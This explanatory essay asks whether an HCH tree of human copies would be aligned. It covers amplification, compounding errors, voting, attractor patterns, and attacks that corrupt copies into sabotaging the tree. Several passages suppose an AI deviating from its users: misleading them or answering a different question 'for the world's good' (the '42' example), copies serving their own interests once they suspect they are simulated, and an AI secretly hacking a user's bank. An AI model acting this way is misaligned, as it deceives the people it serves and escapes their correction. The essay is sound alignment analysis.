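# Would HCH be aligned? Errors, manipulation and harmful optimization in a tree of human copies

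## What HCH is and what it would mean for it to be aligned

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that do what people want. In it, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in January 2016 to define what a person would conclude after far more thought than one lifetime allows. Researchers have since argued about whether such a tree of copies would keep the person's values, even if every copy were perfect.

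### The definition and a small tree

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So when Hugh consults the machine, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this "our best way to precisely specify 'a human's enlightened judgment'", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. The original person is usually called H, but H can also be a group, such as researchers with software and house rules.

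Suppose someone asks Hugh to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and Hugh can't see the proof. He asks three copies of himself one smaller question each. Is n³ − n always the product of three consecutive whole numbers? Is one of any three consecutive whole numbers divisible by 3? Is at least one of them even? The first copy multiplies out (n − 1)n(n + 1), gets n³ − n, and returns "yes" with the working. The second observes that the remainders of consecutive numbers on division by 3 repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, so one of the three numbers has remainder 0. The third observes that odd and even numbers alternate. Hugh now has three short proofs and needs to add only that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

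A copy who got stuck could have split its question again. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, described proofs in this style and added that a copy can also report upward that it made no progress. Vaniver also noted that this could be wasteful, because copies in separate branches never communicate and might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

This lack of communication between branches is specific to *weak* HCH, in which a copy receives one question, returns one answer, and interacts only with the copy above it and the copies it consults. In *strong* HCH, the copies can also write to one another directly and share an external memory. Together they could then carry out any computation that a computer can, and a result from one branch becomes available to all the others. Christiano came to use "HCH" on its own for the strong version, but most other people use it for the weak one,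 which has caused a lot of confusion.

People can only guess how much such a tree could achieve. Vladimir Slepnev, who comments as cousin_it, asked about a tree with ten levels in which each copy works for one day and can hand down ten questions. That tree would have about 1.1 billion copies, which together would do three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if copies could pass along pointers to material elsewhere in the tree, but he admitted that most people were less hopeful. Slepnev was less hopeful too, because a day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

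### One answer or several

Slepnev's ten-level tree has exactly one answer to any question, provided H always reacts the same way to the same messages. Copies at the bottom have nobody to ask, so their answers depend only on H. Those answers determine what the copies one level up will write, and so on to the top. If H(q, M) is the answer H gives to question q with machine M at hand, then M₀(q) is H's unaided answer and Mₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, Mₙ).

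The infinite definition has no base case. It only requires that M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q, and any machine that meets this condition counts as HCH. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the condition becomes M(q) = M(q), which every machine satisfies. Slepnev raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning that same answer. A machine that gives this answer to every question meets the condition, because Hugh consults it, reads the answer, and repeats it, even though no copy ever had to come up with the answer. Slepnev's other example was a tree irrationally convinced that God exists because of a proof that nobody can communicate.

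Christiano accepted the point. If the chains of questions can run on forever, the definition picks out a class of solutions, and someone has to rule out the bad ones. In the same discussion, Richard Kennaway suggested that Hugh resolve to ask only questions "smaller" than the one in front of him, on some scale where nothing can keep shrinking forever. Every chain then ends at a copy who consults nobody. That copy never reads the universal answer and so has no reason to repeat it, and uniqueness follows from the bottom up, as in the ten-level tree. But Hugh has to keep to the rule whatever answers he receives. If a strange message can persuade him to break it, the chains could again run on forever, and even if he keeps to it, the unique answer could still be bad.

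### How training would approximate the tree

Nobody can run a billion copies of a person, so Christiano proposed iterated amplification, a training plan that aims at the same result. It starts with a person, H, and a simple AI assistant, A[0]. H works on questions with help from many copies of A[0], and engineers train a faster model, A[1], to do what that team does. Then H works with copies of A[1], and the cycle repeats. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the plan, summarizes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])). If A[0] imitated H working alone and every later imitation were exact, A[1] would answer like a tree of two levels, A[2] like a tree of three, and the series would approach HCH.

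Real imitations won't be exact. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation is harder than superior skill. His example was that a program that beats a historical Go master is easier to build than one whose play a scholar could not tell from the master's. Christiano agreed and said the plan would need other safeguards against unwanted behavior an imperfect imitator might introduce.

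Whether HCH itself would be aligned is a separate question from whether a model can be trained to imitate it. In one way it comes first, because if the ideal tree would go wrong, better training only brings the model closer to that failure. Participants in the debate therefore assume perfect imitation and ask what could still fail.

### The case for trusting the tree, and the gap in it

The basic argument for optimism is that the tree contains only the judgment of someone we already trust, so no part of it should have goals other than that person's.

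This advantage is large because a reward covers only what engineers check. Suppose they reward a system for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but they can't easily test for everything else it might do. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person avoids this problem because its output has whatever properties that person's output would have had. Yudkowsky called Christiano "reasonably aligned" and thought that exact imitation would get around the whole difficulty.

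This argument covers only one copy. Extending it to the tree requires a further premise, because a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. Yudkowsky made this point with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for shuffling symbols. If one of the replies is a dinner order, the man's own taste in food doesn't influence it, because he doesn't know he is ordering. Similarly, thousands of kind and honest people could work the parts of a computing machine by hand without any of them knowing what it was computing, so their kindness would not affect the result.

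Christiano never relied on the false premise. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning some process that searches hard for outcomes nobody in the system wants. He aimed to start with agents who do no such searching and combine them without adding any. But he conceded that even aligned agents "can implement unaligned optimization", and that the plan is then "back to square one". He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether hard intellectual work splits into pieces small enough for one copy to handle but meaningful enough for that copy's good intentions to affect the work. Christiano believed that experiments could settle this question.

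Groups of AI agents have shown this gap between the alignment of the members and the alignment of the whole. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organizations of several agents on business tasks. The organizations met the business goals better but behaved less ethically, although the developers had given each member alignment training. This is only weak evidence about HCH, because the members were language models with flaws of their own and nobody had chosen them the way one would choose H. But it makes the gap hard to dismiss as a purely philosophical concern.

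### Trying and succeeding

Whether an HCH tree is aligned depends on the definition of "aligned", and Christiano's is weaker than people tend to assume. He calls a system aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. An assistant who thinks you like apples and buys you some, when you actually prefer oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. Knowing more would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Even an assistant who tries to build a safe AI and accidentally builds a dangerous one counts as aligned.

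By this definition, HCH could be aligned and still not be safe to rely on. The definition is meant to isolate the failures Christiano considers most urgent, in which a capable system works toward something its users don't want. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he accepted the comparison with a bad employee but stressed that the scale is different, because machines may come to do virtually all the important thinking, and the bad employees would then be nearly the whole workforce. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, later formalized the idea of "trying" for training objectives.

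The definition is harder to apply to a tree than to a single copy. A copy clearly tries to do things, but it is less clear what a billion copies are trying to do when none of them knows everything the tree is doing. Judging each copy also doesn't settle how to judge the answer at the top.

*ALBA*, a critique of an earlier version of Christiano's plan, objects to carrying the word "aligned" over from a weak agent to a strong one, on the grounds that alignment has no meaning apart from capacity. Its example is a measure of reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few odd ones that people can think up. A much more powerful agent can bring about circumstances outside that range, where nobody has checked the match. The corresponding worry for HCH is that H's values formed in a life with one body and limited time, and the tree would apply them with the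 resources of a civilization. The objection seems right as a warning but is less convincing as a claim that the word means nothing, because "trying to do what H wants" still makes sense in strange circumstances, even when H would need to think for a while about what to want.

### The capital of France

Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, pointed out that even a tree that kept H's values could surprise the people using it. In his example, H knows that outputting "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. If someone asks, "What is the capital of France?", H would say "42", and so would HCH, because it imitates H. HCH would then fail to answer the question because it is aligned.

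The example is contrived, but it counters the common inference that because H is honest and hard-working, the tree will make an honest effort to answer any question it gets. Collman compared this to reasoning that if a person wouldn't do something, they wouldn't do it with a trillion dollars either. Even if H's values carry over to the tree, its plans will depend on its resources, which are vastly greater than H's. An H who would never mislead people for its own sake might still do it to prevent a disaster if there was no time to persuade them openly. The tree would also act on H's values, which are not quite the same as those of the person who asked the question.

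The problem can also arise without a catastrophe at stake. Suppose an accurate answer to your question would improve the world a little, and the answer to a question you didn't think of would improve it a thousand times as much. An H who cares about the world more than about following instructions would send back the second answer. Collman thinks banning off-topic answers does little to help, because it doesn't change H's motives. An H who is forbidden to write "42" will look for a permitted sentence that conveys it.

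A defender of HCH can reply that the tree doesn't need such large ambitions. Its first job would be to help with alignment research, and an obedient tree that answers the question it is given is good enough for that, even if the question is sometimes the wrong one. Collman did not object to wanting an obedient tree. But the case for trusting HCH rests on its doing what H would do, and an obedient tree would sometimes have to do something else. The original argument doesn't cover those situations, and Collman had not seen another argument that does.

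The users could instead pick an H whose principle is to answer the question asked, which is probably easy when the question is about the capital of France. Collman doubted it would be as easy for the questions the tree is meant for, such as a request for the missing piece of a powerful AI design. The answer to that request could change the world, so H may suddenly have reasons to depart from the task at about the time the tree becomes useful. An H who kept to the principle even then would answer "Paris" and let the world end, and Collman had not yet seen an argument for calling that aligned.

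## How rare mistakes and shared habits of thought build up

Suppose each copy in an HCH tree asks ten subquestions, and the tree has six levels below the person at the top. It then has 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 copies. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, and any failure spoils the final answer, the chance of a good answer is 0.999999^1,111,111, or about 33%. The tree fails the other 67% of the time, even though each copy is far more reliable than any real person. A seventh level would raise the failure rate to more than 99.99%.

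A single failure doesn't have to spoil the final answer, though. The copy above may notice the mistake, may have reached the same result another way, or may never use it. Nine in ten copies are on the bottom level, and a mistake made there has to get past six readers to affect the final answer. If every reader catches half of the bad answers, the tree fails about 2% of the time. If they catch nine in ten, it fails about seven times in a million. At that rate, each extra level adds one more failure in a million, because it has ten times as many copies as the level above but each mistake there is a tenth as likely to reach the top.

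Readers can catch arithmetic slips this way, but they will have more trouble with a copy that has stopped trying to help and writes something misleading. Christiano was mainly concerned with this second kind of failure, in which the copy is no longer *corrigible*. He uses the term for a copy that tries to help, stays honest and leaves the user able to correct its mistakes.

### Three copies and a vote

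In October 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification, which combines several copies that each fail rarely and at random into a group that fails even less often. He treats each copy as a random draw that is trying to help with probability 1 − ε and is an adversary with small probability ε.

To make a single decision, three copies discuss the question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of. The group returns the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

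If all three copies are helpful, the answer is good. If two or more are adversaries, the group fails, but the probability of that is only about 3ε². The probability of exactly one adversary is about 3ε. If the group picked a proposal at random in that case, it would choose the adversary's a third of the time, so its overall probability of failure would be ε, the same as for one copy. The group therefore does better than one copy only if the two helpful copies are better than chance at recognizing a good proposal. If they always do, the group fails with a probability of about 3ε². For ε of one in a million, that is three in a trillion, and a tree with such a trio in every position would fail about one time in 300,000.

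Recognizing a good proposal may be hard. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree with each other, they can't identify the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers avoid this problem because a calculation has one right result, so they can run it three times and take the majority result.

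Having many good answers is less of a problem when the voters can judge answers they would not have given themselves. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a math problem and insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model's follow-up was wrong 62 times out of 100. They then had six instances of the model check each follow-up, and generated a new one unless at least four approved. Among 1,000 accepted answers, 15.6% were wrong. The individual checkers were poor, approving 21% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. Watts and Sokol proved that more checking can make the failure rate as low as you like, even with thousands of acceptable answers, if some good answer gets more approval than every bad one. They noted that nobody can guarantee this condition when the range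 of possible answers is enormous.

Long tasks are harder because each of the three copies may have a different plan in mind and propose its first step. Whichever step wins, only the copy that proposed it knows how to continue, and if that copy fails later, the others can't take over. So the copies would have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry on.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities. If two people deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, it will probably have far more influence on the outcome than they do. HCH has an advantage here because a copy of H that goes wrong is still no smarter than H.

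Finally, deliberation takes time away from the question, so reliability costs capability. Suppose one round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ in capability. A round of capability amplification, in which copies combine to solve harder problems, multiplies the failure rate by R′ and gains Δ′. Alternating between them pays off if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost for each unit of reliability regained. For example, suppose capability amplification gains 3 units and makes failures ten times as common, while reliability amplification loses 2 units and makes them a hundred times rarer. Two rounds of the first and one of the second leave the failure rate unchanged and gain 4 units. Christiano thought the condition was "quite plausible but definitely not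 a sure thing". He thought that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent from weak ones.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well on at least one long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They gave each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. They sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and threw out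 responses that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong.

The mathematics is close to that of Christiano's trio. If a call is right with probability p, and the right answer competes with a single wrong one, then the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s),

where k is the lead that an answer needs to win. At an error rate of one in a thousand, taking the first answer every time would produce about a thousand mistakes. A required lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

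This is good evidence that voting can control random errors over a million steps. It is much weaker evidence about HCH, because every move in the puzzle has one right answer and the researchers supplied the strategy, while copies in HCH have to work out for themselves how to split a question. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents repeatedly split multiplication problems into smaller parts and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. That looks more like HCH, though arithmetic also has right answers that are easy to recognize.

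Even in the puzzle, errors weren't fully independent. One step needed 18 votes because two wrong answers kept competing with the right one. In the published samples of both wrong answers, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and chosen the same illegal move. The two counted as different answers only because they gave different positions after the move.

### Mistakes that the copies share

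Voting relies on copies failing at different times. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that if copies are likely to fail on a particular question, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time. If H always reacts the same way to the same message, as in Slepnev's ten-level tree, three copies who get the same question return the same answer, so voting has no effect.

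Even a weak tendency to err together removes most of the benefit of a large group. If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, N voters are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Checking has the same weakness. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that when a checker accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by β/α, where β is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and α the chance that they accept a wrong one. A checker who accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones improves the odds ninefold. But a checker with the same blind spot as the copy who wrote the answer accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the odds don't change.

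One could tell the copies to approach the question in different ways. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this with eight runs of one language model voting on 50 olympiad-level math problems. Runs with identical instructions solved 39.3 problems on average, and an equal mix of four strategies solved 38. The runs' errors were already close to independent, so the new strategies had little to fix, and most were worse than the original. Still, the result suggests that variety can reduce accuracy. Some correct answers also lost the vote. The voting system's best run solved 42 problems, although the model could solve about 45.5 at least once in 20 tries.

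### Habits that repair themselves

Shared errors could also grow as messages pass through the tree. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, described this in terms of *attractors*, messages that tend to make their readers produce more messages of the same kind. Steiner imagined a tree in which each copy works for two weeks and asked which patterns would last.

Questions going down the tree are the simpler case. A copy writes its first subquestion before it gets any answers back, so that subquestion depends only on the question it received. The first questions therefore form a chain in which the same person reacts to one message after another. If very sad text makes H write very sad text, a very sad question at the start will make the whole chain sad. The chain has to end at a copy who asks nothing, but that doesn't remove the sadness from the earlier copies' work.

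Answers passed up the tree are messier, because a copy's answer depends on its question and on several answers from below. No pattern is likely to survive every combination of these, so Steiner looked for patterns that usually survive. A pattern that persists 90% of the time at each level has a 53% chance of lasting six levels. If it persists 99% of the time, the chance is 94%.

A pattern lasts only if the reader's natural reaction restores it when a message departs from it slightly. Steiner thought that a carefully designed sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes its viewers would make a terrible attractor, because a small copying error would break it. Better candidates look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11". Steiner's examples were ways of framing a problem, emotional styles, convincing arguments for working on something else, jokes too good not to share, and seductive conspiracy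 theories.

A pattern lasts because it suits human psychology, including its weaknesses, so a false one can last even when nobody has bad intentions or designs messages to manipulate the others. In an example from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, a copy far down the tree ignores its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is catchy, the next copy passes it up, whether or not it's correct. A large tree may produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people are most inclined to repeat.

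Steiner expected these problems to be worst for philosophical questions. When a copy gets a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6, it can check every line, so an unhelpful mood or framing does little damage. On a question about what to value, H may start with an unproductive way of thinking, and every new copy will start with it too and use it to divide the question and interpret the answers. If H instead asks copies to look widely for arguments that might change H's mind, they may return the arguments that are best at changing minds, which are attractors again. Steiner concluded that HCH depends heavily on "philosophical luck".

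A tree's values could drift this way without an attacker. Even if every copy imitates H perfectly and each step is something H would really do, the answer at the top can be one that H would have rejected at the start. That answer may still be an improvement, since people also change their minds for good reasons. But the persistence of a view in the tree is poor evidence of whether the copies adopted it for good reasons.

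### What happens when models talk to themselves

Language models settle into patterns when they talk to copies of themselves. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics with seven models. When two copies of one model talked, their messages started out similar to those of other models but moved apart from them, and each model settled into its own characteristic pattern whatever the topic. Copies of some models flattered each other, while Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself. However, the models' opinions did not consistently become more extreme, so a stable style of talking need not mean a growing bias.

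*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested whether such conversations also change stated beliefs. Pairs of copies exchanged 60 messages with no set task. Four of the seven models ended up in what Anthropic had earlier called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a mix of meditative language and symbols. On surveys afterwards, models agreed more with moral relativism and less with mechanistic explanations of the world, though nobody had argued for either change. The survey that covered morality followed only one conversation per model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

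This drift did not make the models behave worse by the researchers' measure, and every model with room to improve gave a larger share of safe responses to harmful requests after the conversations. The spiritual content may not be the cause, since a conversation about arithmetic also made one of the models safer. But a change in moral outlook would matter for HCH even if it made the answers look safer, because the tree is supposed to reflect what H values.

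These experiments show that repeated messages between copies can shift stated values even when no copy is trying to shift them. They don't show which patterns people would fall into or how strong those patterns would be. The models could see the whole conversation and had no task, whereas a copy in weak HCH starts fresh with a specific question. Models are also unreliable stand-ins for groups of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models reached identical answers more often than the people they were replaying, and on a new version of the puzzle those answers were mostly wrong. On a subjective task, the models agreed less than the people did. So we can't assume that people would show the same effect in a weaker form. A better test would pass real questions and answers along chains of people. Steiner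 wondered whether anyone had data on how easily emotion spreads in a game of telephone.

### Would our own research do any better?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, replied to Steiner that human researchers face the same danger. If people could plausibly solve the alignment problem themselves, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of them should solve it too. If the imitation ends up in a bad attractor, human research would presumably have ended up there as well.

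Steiner agreed that a person's life also has attractors, but saw three differences in HCH. All the copies have the same psychology. They pass each other far less information than a person carries from one day to the next. And each copy has to return something that counts as an answer.

Kosoy thought the last difference was not a real constraint. H could ask for the best ideas about AI alignment that n rounds of work can produce. Each copy would pass down the same request with n − 1 rounds, study the answer, and spend the rest of its time improving it. Copies would need time to learn the earlier results from text, but longer rounds could provide it. To address the shared psychology, the tree could imitate many people rather than one, perhaps the whole AI safety community. Steiner accepted that these problems have fairly obvious solutions if we can imitate people directly, but expected them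 to be harder to solve in systems that iterated amplification trains to approximate HCH.

Using many people should help if they make different mistakes, but groups of language models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Human experts probably differ more than models trained on much the same text, but a community with shared teachers and favorite ideas has common blind spots too. A mixed group also wouldn't necessarily average out its members' habits. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two ended up 23.6% closer together on average than when each talked to itself, but the influence was uneven. Claude Haiku shifted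 its partners' style toward its own much more than they shifted its style toward theirs.

Kosoy's argument shows that attractors are not a defect unique to HCH, but it is weaker support for trusting the tree's answer. Human researchers can argue for years, run experiments and meet people who think differently, while the tree has only short messages between copies in place of all that.

### The comparison with bureaucracies

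Wentworth thought people are optimistic about HCH because they misunderstand why bureaucracies fail. The usual explanation is selfishness, which a tree of copies would avoid. In Wentworth's experience, most people in bureaucracies mean well, and even startups of about 20 people with common goals had plenty of coordination problems. Good ways to divide a problem are rare and hard to find. It is also hard to judge specialist work without specialist knowledge, so someone who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fraud can't solve that by delegating the choice of expert.

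Collman replied that this mostly makes HCH inefficient. H could be a hand-picked team, and more than 99% of the tree's effort could go into checking, with many groups trying different approaches and criticizing each other's work. A careful team that couldn't solve the problem would be more likely to admit it than to return a harmful answer. Collman found Wentworth's objection more convincing against trained approximations of HCH, which may not be able to do so much checking.

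Wentworth didn't think more effort would be enough, because H has to know what to check. If the team overlooks an important question, its copies will probably overlook it too, and their answers won't reveal the gap. Collman thought a good team would find most of the necessary precautions, and that nobody could write out the full list in advance. Wentworth was much more optimistic about a tree whose copies could run experiments, since the results could contradict a belief they all shared.

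## Arguments that would corrupt every copy of the person

People form their values in a limited range of situations, and nobody knows what those values would lead to far outside it. Machine classifiers have two related weaknesses. A model that learned to find bone tumors in one hospital's X-rays may fail on another hospital's, and someone who studies the model can alter an image slightly to make the model reliably give the wrong answer. In 2018, Wei Dai, a longtime critic of Christiano's plan, argued that human values probably have both weaknesses. Dai suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behavior around it.

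One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures have evolved by accident. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does saving it first make a difference, even if you never plan to resume it? What if other copies of the game contain the same creatures? Our intuitions didn't develop for such cases. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

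Even an aligned AI could corrupt someone's values by accident, for example if they asked for a moral argument and it gave them one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people could use AI to corrupt someone's values on purpose. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily measure whether the target has accepted the new values, while defenders have no clear way to tell manipulation from useful information.

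Some commenters had more faith in people. One thought explicit reasoning should let us notice when a question is outside our experience. Another trusted gut feelings, which can lead us to reject a grand theory of society that calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but both can be wrong in the same direction, and one can override the other. People fall for cults and conspiracy theories despite having both. A tree that does millions of years of work would test these safeguards much harder than other people do.

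### Copies who know where they are

Dai thought people would be safer in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, away from strange situations and manipulators. Copies in HCH could work in such an environment, but they might realize where they are. Slepnev pointed out that an idealized version of a person could conclude they are probably in a simulation and change their behavior. Dai added that the simulated person might look after their own interests instead of the original person's.

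In a tree of 1,111,111 copies, a copy who wonders which one they are has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being at the top. A copy who acted on this reasoning would still be a perfect imitation, because H would think and act the same way in that position. But the users chose H for how H behaves at work, where H expects to go home and live with the results. They know much less about how H would answer a question after concluding that the simulation ends once the answer is sent.

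### Ten copies, one argument

Christiano defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes its reader stop cooperating. It could be a threat, a trick, or a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Voting among copies helps against random failures but not against attacks, because an argument that would persuade H to sabotage the tree would persuade all ten copies in a vote of ten. A corrupted copy can also pass the argument on in its subquestions and its answer, so a single exposure could corrupt much of the tree.

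### Splitting questions until they are harmless

Christiano's remedy is *security amplification*, which combines copies into a group that is harder to attack than one copy. He hoped that a large group could answer a complicated question without any copy reading anything complicated, and that simple messages would be safe.

For example, he imagined a reader who fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". In the group, one copy receives the sentence only as a list of pointers, one for each word. Each pointer leads to another copy, who has seen that word and can answer questions about it. The copies can work out what the sentence means without any one of them reading the whole sentence. An attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which is harder if they vary their wording at random.

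To define "simple", Christiano imagined picking questions at random by a mixture of sensible methods. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a million picks has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Suppose that half the time, the method is to pick a random question and then take one of its N subquestions. If a subquestion Q′ can come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

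µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + ...) / 2N.

The subquestion "When did this event happen?" can come up when someone asks whether the event caused the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and both questions add to its probability. If each question has N = 16 subquestions, 2N is 32. If exactly 32 equally likely questions could have led to a subquestion Q′, then Q′ is at least as probable as each of them, and so no more complex. If more than 32 could have, Q′ is simpler. Since 32 is 2⁵, a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from to be no more complex than that question.

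If the copies can keep splitting a task until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one copy, no copy ever reads an attack. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex, and a group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) not containing an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). People could test the lower number directly. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a working year, and he guessed that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as picking questions at random. He was certain that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected someone could improve on it.

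Splitting a sentence into words doesn't help with an argument that is too persuasive, because someone eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested judging it in small steps, such as whether one claim follows from two others, and then asking whether someone who knew how the judging went should accept the result. If a step was misleading, copies could split it further.

The remaining danger is an argument that convinces H at every level of review, which would limit how secure the group could get. Christiano found it hard to think of such an argument that was plainly wrong, and wondered whether accepting one that survived so much scrutiny would be a mistake. But every reviewer is a copy of H, so a flaw in how H judges arguments could survive all the reviews. He later added that splitting up messages this way can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

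### What a translator loses

A good translator can't explain everything they know about translating, and has to see a sentence to use the knowledge they can't explain. If each copy may read only a fragment, the group loses some of this skill, and after enough splitting it may only be able to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss. The group would have to work with the skill that remains and learn to use outside resources, such as human translators, safely.

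Dai, who had suggested the translation example, argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that the group could similarly lose its understanding of how to help people. As Dai tried to describe it, being helpful involves forming a picture of the user, using it to work out what a request means, and finding an action that respects the request and the user's values while keeping the user in control. Much of this relies on knowledge and judgment that people can't put into words. Copies who see only fragments would take requests too literally, and might not notice that a sentence is ambiguous, because that takes a good grasp of the language.

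The group could try to relearn these skills from books, recordings, or questions to people outside the tree. Dai saw two problems with this. First, if the copies contribute only literal-minded steps, it isn't clear why they would learn the skills better than ordinary machine learning would. Second, long exchanges could corrupt the people outside too, while short ones would leave out the knowledge the group needs.

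Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, because it doesn't know the user would consider this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence, not of corrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He expected a competent AI to avoid such an easy mistake, and hoped to find a simple core of reasoning that never works against the user and gets better at understanding people as more copies combine.

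Dai then admitted to misunderstanding what Christiano meant by "corrigible", and Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection". Christiano's distinction answers the charge that the tree would stop *trying* to help. But Dai argued that an AI much worse than a typical person at understanding its user would have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano thought such an AI might not be more dangerous overall, because understanding the user is only one of many things that matter.

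Dai also worried that copies who see only tiny pieces would be "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that someone could program into a computer. Christiano answered that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, and that training could produce a fast approximation of it. Even a person who reads very little at a time can do more than hand-written code. This is a reasonable case for the training method, but it no longer relies much on the human judgment that made HCH attractive.

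### Long messages or short ones

The alignment researcher William Saunders described a choice between two kinds of overseer in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A *high-bandwidth overseer* is a copy who can read ordinary requests and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with them. This copy can use common sense, but an attack can reach them and spread. A *low-bandwidth overseer* sees only messages from a limited set, small enough that people can check it for attacks.

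The messages would have to be very short. Two words from a 10,000-word vocabulary give 10⁸ possible messages, and seven words give 10²⁸, close to the number Christiano considered unsafe. An image with 10⁸ possible versions would have about six pixels in 16 shades of gray.

With so few possible messages, people could write down H's response to each one and replace H with the list. At 200,000 messages a year, one person would need 500 years to write 10⁸ responses, so a team of a thousand could do it in six months. Saunders therefore suggested asking whether huge numbers of copies of such a list could do a task. If not, low-bandwidth copies of H can't do it either.

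Some tasks that seem to require seeing the whole may still be possible. Christiano tried a game in which two people argue about what an image shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed the honest player could win quite easily, and that copies could classify the image by following the same steps in reverse. But fixed pixels can settle a disagreement about an image, and there may be nothing similar to settle a question about what someone really wants.

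Saunders warned against confusing the two versions. Someone might find the plan plausible because they imagine people using common sense, and then count Christiano's confidence as further support, although he was most confident about the version with short messages. That version also requires more work before starting, because researchers have to learn how to split tasks safely and handle philosophical questions explicitly. Saunders became more nervous about the plan, but still thought long messages might be good enough for limited tasks over a limited time.

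### Ideologies, threats and strings of nonsense

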